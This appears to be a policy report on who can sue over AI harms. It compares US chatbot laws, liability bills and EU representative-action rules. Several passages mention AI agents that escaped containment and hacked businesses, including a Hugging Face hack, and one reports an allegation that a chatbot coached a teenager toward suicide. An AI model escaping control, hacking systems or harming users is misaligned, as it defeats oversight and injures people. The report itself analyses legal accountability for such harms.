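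### The case against private suits over AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, argues that private suits over AI should be limited to compensating people for actual injuries and that state attorneys general should enforce everything else. Its authors, Goldberg and Hansen, work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies.

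Critics mainly object that lawyers who profit from suing look for widespread technical violations, whether or not anyone was hurt, and that defendants settle because losing could ruin them. They call BIPA the worst example and cite the Chamber of Progress study, which found that plaintiffs received $506 on average, while lawyers received $11.5 million.

That comparison is misleading because it sets one person's payment against the lawyers' total. If 50,000 people each received $506, the class would get about $25 million and the lawyers about 31 percent of the combined total. If only 5,000 people did, the lawyers would get 82 percent. These averages can't show how often lawyers take too much, though the Clearview class settlement suggests that they sometimes do.

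The paper also argues that AI errors are hard to trace, and that an attorney general can investigate first and let a well-meaning company fix the problem, while private lawyers "sue first and ask questions later". This argument is persuasive when the dispute is about whether a developer tested a model properly, but it has little force when the violation is obvious, as when a company never asked for consent.

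Goldberg and Hansen say that existing laws against fraud and discrimination protect people whom AI injures. Those laws would have done little for most people in Clearview's database, who did not know they were in it and could not have proved a loss. Goldberg and Hansen oppose private suits, and they also oppose any penalty for using AI unless someone used it maliciously and caused specific harm. By that standard, even an attorney general could not penalize a developer for skipping a safety report.

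The best defense of private suits is still that they allow enforcement when officials are reluctant to act. Agencies in Illinois were among Clearview's customers, and a state attorney general might hesitate to challenge a tool that local police were using. The same conflict could arise with frontier developers, which sell their models to governments. The *Rosenbach* justices' argument about prevention also applies to AI, because a duty to assess a model before release does little to prevent harm if people can sue only after the model has hurt them.

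### Which objections apply to injunctions

Many of the paper's objections concern money, and they lose much of their force against a suit like the ACLU's:

| Objection | Suits for damages | Suits for injunctions only |
|---|---|---|
| Companies settle weak claims for fear of ruin | Strong, especially in large class actions | Weak, unless the order would end the business |
| Lawyers gain more than the people they represent | Sometimes true | Limited to court-awarded fees |
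| A class settlement ends the claims of people with real injuries | Strong | Weak, since the ACLU's settlement released only the plaintiffs' own claims |
| Plaintiffs sue over trivial violations | Strong | Weaker, though fees can still attract such suits |
| Plaintiffs sue before they understand what went wrong | Applies | Applies equally |
| A judge without technical expertise may block a useful product | Weak | Strong |

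The last objection deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. A company can treat damages as a cost of doing business, but it must obey an injunction, and the Clearview order closed the company's private market nationwide under one state's law. A mistaken order like that could do more harm than a mistaken award of $1,000. The risk is small when an order only requires a developer to publish a missing report, but much greater when it stops the developer from training or releasing a model.

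Limiting plaintiffs to injunctions also makes suits rarer. The ACLU and Edelson, the private firm that worked with it, could spend two years on a case that brought in $250,000 because the ACLU has donors and Edelson also brings BIPA class actions for damages. At $600 an hour, $250,000 pays for about 417 hours of work, which is very little for six plaintiffs in a contested case. A legislature that dropped statutory damages to avoid BIPA's excesses would therefore need to offer generous fee awards.

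## Rights to sue for people harmed: chatbot laws and liability bills

Illinois lets people sue over a face scan without proving that it harmed them, but legislatures writing AI safety laws have been more cautious. Apart from SB 53's protection for whistleblowers, the rights to sue they have enacted mostly belong to users whom a product has already injured. Most of these rights are in laws on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user. Bills in Congress and Minnesota would give similar rights to people harmed by other kinds of AI.

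### California's SB 243

Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. The National Law Review describes California as the first state to combine specific safety rules for companion chatbots with a private right of action. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

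A person who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" can sue for all of the following:

- an injunction
- actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater
- reasonable attorney's fees and costs

SB 243 does not require the plaintiff to give notice or a chance to cure, and it does not entitle a winning operator to fees. It requires "injury in fact," a phrase that voters also added to the Unfair Competition Law in 2004, but unlike that law it does not require the plaintiff to have lost money or property. A teenager whose health suffered could therefore sue, but a parent who merely noticed that an operator had not published its protocol probably could not.

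The $1,000 minimum matters most when the harm is small or hard to value. Families with severe losses were already suing under older laws. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, allege that ChatGPT coached him to commit suicide, according to CalMatters. In a case like theirs, actual damages would far exceed $1,000, so the new law would mainly add attorney's fees.

Legislators did not say how to count violations. Suppose an operator knows that a user is 15, and she chats for seven hours every Saturday for 30 weeks without a reminder. The operator has missed two reminders each Saturday, or 60 in all. The minimum damages would be $60,000 if each missed reminder counts as a violation, but $1,000 if a judge treats them as one continuing violation. Illinois amended its biometric law after a similar question led to enormous potential liability. The girl would also have to prove that the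 missing reminders injured her, for example because she lost sleep.

SB 243 does not name a public enforcer. The attorney general can presumably use the Unfair Competition Law against an operator that never publishes its protocol, because SB 243 leaves remedies under other laws in place.

### Oregon and the other chatbot laws

Oregon enacted SB 1546 on March 31, 2026, after votes of 26–1 and 52–0. The law takes effect in January 2027 and regulates what chatbots say to minors more closely than California does. An operator must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a minor or making the minor feel guilty about ending a conversation. These duties apply if the operator has reason to believe the user is a minor, while California requires actual knowledge.

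Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) gives a similar right to sue to an individual who suffers a loss of money or property "or other injury in fact". The plaintiff can seek an injunction and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A judge "may" award attorney's fees to a winning plaintiff, whereas California lists fees among the relief a plaintiff can recover.

According to the law firm Miller Nash, in *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, the attorney general cannot enforce SB 1546. The law requires operators to publish a yearly report on how often they referred users to crisis services, but a missing report will rarely injure anyone, so it is hard to see who could sue over it. California's attorney general, by contrast, could sue over a failure to publish a report required by SB 53.

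Baker Botts, another law firm, predicts in *Oregon SB 1546* that the Oregon law will shift companies from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay". Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, objects in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that private suits raise costs and invite bad-faith claims against small companies. The injury requirement should exclude some of those claims, but weak claims will still be expensive to defend, and a startup that wins has no right to recover its attorney's fees under either law.

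Washington's HB 2225, signed a week before Oregon's law, instead treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and injured people can enforce. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that people may have less incentive to sue because HB 2225 contains no statutory damages. The Act also covers only injuries to business or property, so it may be of little use to a family whose child has self-harmed.

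According to Engine, Tennessee went furthest. Its SB 1493 makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. It also allows private suits for $150,000 in damages and lets courts order a company to shut down or retrain a model.

| Law | Who can enforce it | Damages set by the chatbot law |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (2025) | Injured people | At least $1,000 per violation |
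| New Hampshire HB 143 (2025) | Affected individuals, among others | Not reported |
| New York S-3008C (2025) | Attorney general | None; civil penalties instead |
| Oregon SB 1546 (2026) | Injured people | At least $1,000 per violation |
| Tennessee SB 1493 (2026) | Private plaintiffs and prosecutors | $150,000 |
| Washington HB 2225 (2026) | Attorney general and injured people | None |

The entries for New Hampshire and New York come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation*. At least five chatbot laws allow private suits, three of them enacted in 2026, and at least one relies on the attorney general. The true totals are probably higher. Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026 and found that at least a dozen became law, but it names the enforcer for only a few.

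### How a right to sue disappeared in bargaining

When Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if they were foreseeably capable of harming a child. He argued that the bill was broad enough to amount to a ban for minors. A week later its supporters, led by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, filed a ballot initiative with much of the same language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*.

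The initiative would have let children who suffered "actual harm", such as serious injury or self-harm, sue AI companies that broke its rules. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025) says that a child could have received the greater of two amounts:

- $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child
- three times the child's actual damages

The $1 million cap applied only to the first amount. A child with $2 million in medical costs and suffering could have claimed $6 million, plus attorney's fees.

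OpenAI filed a rival measure on December 5, 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. CalMatters reported that the measure largely repeated existing law and that critics called it a manipulative attempt to block stronger protections. Each measure provided that the one with more "yes" votes would win. Even if voters had approved Common Sense's damages provision, it would not have taken effect if OpenAI's measure had received more votes.

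The two sides merged their measures in January 2026 into the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which the law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk submitted to the state. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* kept the right to sue over SB 243's original duties but gave the attorney general exclusive authority over nearly all the new ones, including age estimation, risk assessments and parental controls.

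| | Common Sense initiative | Merged measure |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the new duties | Attorney general and harmed children | Attorney general |
| Penalties the state can seek | $25,000 per violation | $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct or misleading information |
| Damages for breach of the new duties | $5,000 per violation (capped) or triple damages | None |

The merged measure also barred Unfair Competition Law claims based on a breach of the new duties. It preserved a child's or parent's right to seek damages for actual harm under other state laws, but only in an individual suit. A company could have argued that this wording ruled out class actions.

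Common Sense had justified its original initiative with its research finding that seven in ten teenagers had used companion chatbots and that the technology was too dangerous for minors. The merged text describes the measure as a "balanced approach" that protects children while encouraging innovation. CalMatters reported no explanation from either side for dropping the new right to damages. OpenAI had an obvious interest in avoiding triple damages. Common Sense kept independent audits and no longer faced a competing measure from a wealthy opponent, in a state where technology companies had spent $200 million on a single initiative in 2020. That may have seemed worth giving up the right to damages.

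Legislators had made the opposite trade with SB 243, dropping its requirement for independent audits and keeping the right to sue. In July 2025 the bill still included both, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 243*. The two would have worked better together, because an audit could show an injured family what the company knew. Even under the merged measure, though, the full audit reports would have been confidential.

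Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, called the merger a breakthrough but wanted legislators to handle the issue. He worried that a constitutional amendment would be too hard to update. The measure would instead have amended an ordinary statute, which the legislature could have changed by a two-thirds vote if the change furthered the measure's purposes. California cleared the measure for signature gathering on February 10, and Ballotpedia still listed it at that stage in April. Padilla also carried a follow-up chatbot bill, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of it, *SB 300*, lists the $1,000 right to sue as existing law.

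### Four liability proposals

Chatbot laws cover one kind of product. Four other proposals would let people harmed by a wider range of AI systems sue the developers.

| Proposal | Plaintiff | Harm required | Remedies | Attorney's fees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota HF 4532 | Person harmed by a violation | Harm from the violation | Damages and other court orders | Yes | Sent to committee, March 2026 |
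| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, classes, attorneys general | Physical, financial, reputational or emotional harm, or property damage | Damages and injunctions | Yes | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 |
| Blackburn bill | Private parties, attorneys general | Harm from a defective or unreasonably dangerous product | Liability for the harm | Reported only for data claims | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| House draft (CLAIM Act) | People harmed, including third parties | Harm caused by AI | Damages | Not reported | Draft, October 2026 |

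HF 4532 is the only one of the four built around a frontier safety law like SB 53. According to track.mn's *HF4532*, an automated summary, the bill would prohibit deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as death or serious injury to 25 or more people. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts New York's legislature approved before its governor negotiated them down. A single injured person could apparently sue, because the 25-person threshold applies to the risk a developer must avoid, not to the plaintiff's own loss.

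Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would apply product liability law to AI. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a plaintiff must show that one of the following caused the harm:

1. The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
2. It did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
3. The system did not live up to an express promise.
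4. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer took all possible care.

A plaintiff who blames the design must usually show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. But if the system violates an applicable product safety statute, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses. If judges counted SB 53 as such a statute, a developer that skipped promised tests would find it much harder to defend its design. The injured person would still have to prove that the defect caused the harm. The bill would also stop companies from using their terms of service to waive users' rights or dictate where they can sue.

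Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed private suits over defective AI products in a much broader bill. CFO Dive reported in December 2025 that people could also sue companies for training models on their personal data without explicit consent, and could seek statutory and punitive damages, injunctions and fees. Large developers would send reports on catastrophic risk to the Department of Homeland Security, and the bill would override state laws on managing that risk. Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits now suing to halt frontier development, said the proposal would weaken accountability. The bill was still a discussion draft when the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reviewed it in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

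The House draft is Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), third parties could sue developers more easily under it. Third parties would not have to prove carelessness, because a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would help a company like Hugging Face, which could not find out before the hack how carefully OpenAI was testing its agents.

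Trahan's party, the Democrats, won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) lists company liability among the subjects of the party's planned legislation.

### Catastrophic risk and the injury requirement

Requiring an injury works reasonably well for chatbots. They harm people one at a time, so a suit by an early victim can protect later users. But a catastrophe may have no early victims. If a developer skips tests that would have shown its model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, nobody can bring a claim for harm under any of the four proposals until someone uses the model that way. Under the AI LEAD Act, even an attorney general would apparently have to show that the model had hurt somebody. Oldham's initiative would have avoided this problem by letting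 residents sue over an ongoing violation.

Supporters of liability reply that it works in advance, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will try to prevent them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable was the "best way to guarantee safety", Stanciuc reports. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators made a similar argument for civil and criminal liability over rogue AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have since introduced a bill to make developers liable if they do not reasonably limit their models' hacking abilities.

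For many risks, the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to take precautions. A developer that faces a one-in-ten chance of a $100 million judgment should be willing to spend up to $10 million to eliminate that risk, even if nobody ever sues. It also knows its own systems better than a regulator does, so it can choose the cheapest precautions. Lawsuits over small accidents can also help prevent large ones. A business hacked by escaped AI agents can sue now, and if that leads the developer to improve containment, a more serious escape becomes less likely.

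But a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society would benefit from spending up to that much to remove the risk. The developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million. Liability gives it a reason to spend just 5 percent of what removing the risk is worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Mandatory insurance could reduce it, but only up to the amount insurers could pay.

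Deterrence also depends on companies expecting to lose in court, and under current law a loss is far from certain. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who must pay when an AI agent causes damage, or on how careful a developer has to be. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. According to Stanciuc, the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that there might be nobody to hold liable even when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

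Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Trahan's draft would go further by making the developer's level of care irrelevant to liability, though neither change would ensure that a company could pay for a catastrophe.

A law can compensate victims and also let people enforce safety duties before anyone is hurt. SB 243 requires an injury for both damages and an injunction, but a frontier AI law could require one only for damages. Injured people would then recover their losses, and a resident or an advocacy group could ask a state court to make a developer run the tests it had promised.

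## Representative actions in the European Union

The European Union already separates court orders from compensation in roughly this way. A consumer organization can ask a court to stop an illegal practice without showing that anyone lost money, while compensation goes only to people the practice harmed. But the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), known as the Representative Actions Directive, reserves these cases for "qualified entities", which are consumer organizations and public bodies that a member state has approved in advance.

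A directive is an EU law that member states carry out through their own legislation. This directive has applied to new cases since June 25, 2023. Each member state must offer at least one procedure that meets the directive's requirements, but can keep others.

### How an organization gets approved

An organization that wants to sue in other member states must meet the same criteria everywhere. It must:

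- have at least 12 months of public activity protecting consumers
- have consumer protection as part of its official purpose
- be a nonprofit and not be insolvent
- be independent of businesses and investors with a financial interest in its suits, and have procedures to keep it so
- publish its sources of funding, its structure and its activities

A country must approve any organization that applies and meets these criteria, and must check at least every five years that the organization still meets them. For domestic suits, each country can set its own criteria and can approve an organization for a single case.

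The cross-border criteria would exclude a group formed a week before suing and a group under a competitor's influence, both of which Oldham's undefined "public-interest organizations" might have included. In suits for compensation, the defendant's competitors are also barred from funding the case, and a judge who doubts the funding can either require the organization to refuse the money or deny the organization standing.

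The drawback is that only organizations that protect consumers can be approved. A watchdog like the Midas Project would have to persuade a government that checking AI companies' safety promises counts as consumer protection. Approval also gives governments some influence over who can sue, although they must approve every organization that meets the criteria for cross-border actions.

### Injunctions without proof of loss

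An approved organization does not have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company acted intentionally or carelessly. A court can order the company to stop the practice or to provide information that it illegally left out. In a US federal court, the same organization would first have to show that the missing information had injured it or its members.

The directive also covers violations that ended before the suit began, because a court may still need to prevent them from recurring or establish that the practice was illegal. The manufacturer in *Steel Co.*, which filed its overdue forms after receiving a notice, could not have defeated such a suit through late compliance alone.

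An organization that has presented the evidence it can reasonably obtain, and has enough to support a case, may also ask the court to order the company to disclose more. This would matter in a dispute about safety testing, where the developer holds nearly all the records.

### Two weeks to stop

Article 8 lets a member state require the organization to consult the company before seeking a final injunction. If the company has not stopped the infringement within two weeks of receiving the consultation request, the organization can sue immediately. By comparison, the notice period under the US Clean Water Act is 60 days.

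Unlike Oldham's clause, the consultation requirement has an exception for temporary injunctions, so an organization that learns of an urgent danger can go straight to court.

The directive does not say whether a company that stops the violation within the two weeks can still be sued. The purpose of the consultation suggests that it should not be, but the directive also allows suits over violations that have ended, so the answer depends on national law. In Germany, a consumer body normally begins with a formal warning letter, and courts presume that a company that broke the law will do so again unless it signs a promise to pay a penalty for any repetition. Under this rule, a developer could not publish its report late every year and avoid suit each time by complying after a letter.

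German law also lets the sender of a justified warning recover its costs even if the company complies at once, whereas under American fee rules the sender bears them. But German consumer bodies usually claim a flat sum of a few hundred euros, which would pay for very little of an investigation into a frontier model.

### What loser-pays does to a small organization

In suits for compensation, the directive requires the losing side to pay the winner's costs, except those incurred unnecessarily. It leaves the costs of injunction suits to national law, which in Germany and many other member states follows the same principle.

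Suppose a consumer body with €500,000 in reserves brings five suits. Each suit costs each side €150,000, and the body has an 80 percent chance of winning each one. Under loser-pays, a defeat costs it €300,000, so two defeats would bankrupt it. The chance of at least two defeats in five is about 26 percent. Under one-way fee-shifting, a defeat would cost it only €150,000, so it could survive three. The chance of four or more defeats is below 1 percent.

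An organization in this position has good reason to avoid claims under a new law that no court has interpreted. If its chance of winning each suit fell to 60 percent, its risk of bankruptcy would rise to about 66 percent.

Some countries reduce the financial risk of suing by limiting the costs a winner can recover. In Germany, the loser generally repays lawyers' fees on a statutory scale tied to the value of the dispute, so a winning developer cannot recover the full cost of an expensive legal team. The directive also requires member states to take measures so that costs do not prevent approved organizations from suing. It suggests public funding, lower court fees or legal aid, but does not oblige governments to finance the suits.

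Private suits are a weaker safeguard against officials losing interest in enforcement if those officials also fund the plaintiff. Germany's main consumer federation, vzbv, for example, gets most of its budget from the federal government.

### Complaints under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the public a right to complain but no general right to sue. Under Article 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, any person or organization with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. The complainant need not be a consumer, an approved organization or a victim.

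The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not require it to open a case or reply by a deadline. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes the Act's rights as limited compared with those under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR, for example, lets people take a regulator to court if it fails to handle their complaint. The European Commission's *Recital 170*, part of the Act's explanatory text, says people keep the remedies they have under other laws.

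Many complaints about chatbots will fall to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, generally gives the office exclusive authority over AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can act on an Article 85 complaint. If a national regulator asks it to intervene, it must say within four months whether it will, but members of the public have no similar right to an answer.

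The Commission also has exclusive authority over the general-purpose models themselves. This looks much like SB 53's reliance on the attorney general, except that the EU has opened the Act to private enforcement. Article 110 adds the whole AI Act to the directive's list of laws as item 68 (European Commission, *Article 110*). The July amendments brought this change forward by six days, to July 27, 2026.

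### Which duties already apply

The same amendments postponed many of the duties that a consumer body would most want to enforce. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including on some manipulative AI | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | August 2, 2026 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
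| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A consumer body could sue a company today for hiding that its chatbot is AI, but must wait another year to enforce the Act's rules on software that scores loan applicants.

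### Could a consumer body sue a frontier developer?

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American companies, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

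It is unclear whether a consumer body can enforce these duties, because the directive covers a listed law only to the extent that it protects consumers. A developer would argue that its incident reports and risk assessments go to the AI Office, not to consumers. The consumer body could reply that systemic risks include dangers to public health and safety, and that consumers are part of the public. It could add that the EU listed the entire AI Act but only particular articles of some other laws. The full listing helps its case but may not show that every provision protects consumers, since singling out the consumer provisions was not always feasible, according to the directive's explanatory text.

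The developer would also cite the clause giving the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models. That clause is broader than SB 53's, which covers only civil penalties. The consumer body would answer that the clause divides work between the Commission and national regulators and does not mention courts. It could also cite Article 110, which expressly opens the Act to representative actions, while Californians have no such provision to cite. Both readings are reasonable, so an organization that must pay if it loses might not want to bring the first case.

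A successful representative action might achieve less than a suit under SB 53 could. The AI Act does not require developers to publish a full safety report when they release a model, because most of the documentation goes to regulators and business customers. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, and a failure to do so would be easy to prove. But the summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders, so its link to consumers is weak.

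A consumer body also could not use the Act to stop a company from training a more capable model, as the four nonprofits are trying to do in San Francisco, because the Act generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI could raise the same exclusion in a dispute like the one over the Hugging Face hack, at least if the agents ran on unreleased models.

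A misleading advertisement would be a better target for a representative action. The directive also lists the EU's law on unfair commercial practices, and the AI Act leaves consumer protection law intact. If a developer falsely told consumers that independent experts had tested a chatbot, a consumer body could seek an injunction without relying on the AI Act.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

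The Representative Actions Directive lets consumers recover money only where another law entitles them to it. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make compensation claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would also have let approved organizations bring collective claims for damages by adding it to the list of laws they can enforce, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Liability Directive AILD-Art.6*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

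Consumers still have the EU's product liability rules, which are on the list. A new version treats software, including AI, as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. But the rules compensate for losses such as injury and property damage, so they do not help anyone act before an accident.

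### Suits over AI so far

German consumer organizations have begun suing AI companies, with mixed results. In May 2025 the consumer organization for North Rhine-Westphalia asked a Cologne appeals court for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court refused, finding after a preliminary review that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts.

vzbv did better against Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Snap told people using its My AI chatbot that it might use what they typed to personalize advertising. On September 17, 2026, the Cologne Regional Court upheld all of vzbv's claims. Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, explains that the chatbot processed sensitive data, such as information about health, without the explicit consent that the GDPR requires.

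Snap argued that it had advised users not to share such information, but the judges considered this a mere recommendation that most users would never see. They noted that the chatbot invited people to ask it all kinds of questions, and that Snapchat was open to children from age 13. vzbv's *Urteil* emphasizes the use of minors' data for advertising. The court also objected to pre-ticked consent boxes and to settings that preselected alcohol and gambling as advertising topics for minors.

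Snap must stop these practices and pay for vzbv's warning letter. It faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order (Rijo, 2026, *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*). The docket number dates the suit to 2024, so vzbv waited roughly two years for this first-instance judgment.

Other disputes concern subscriptions. Brandenburg's consumer organization sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that the company made ChatGPT Plus too hard to cancel and gave itself too much freedom to raise prices. ctsd's *OpenAI vor Gericht* (2026), an article by a German consultancy, says warning letters and settlement talks had failed and reports no ruling as of late November. Gerke, in *KI-Abonnements auf dem juristischen Prüfstand*, reports that Lower Saxony's consumer organization sent formal warnings to the European branches of OpenAI and Anthropic over their subscriptions.

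None of these disputes depended on the AI Act's safety duties. The suits against Meta and Snap began before Article 110 took effect, and the subscription cases rest on ordinary consumer law, which German courts have applied for decades. Such claims are much safer than an untested argument about systemic risk for an organization that pays both sides' costs when it loses.
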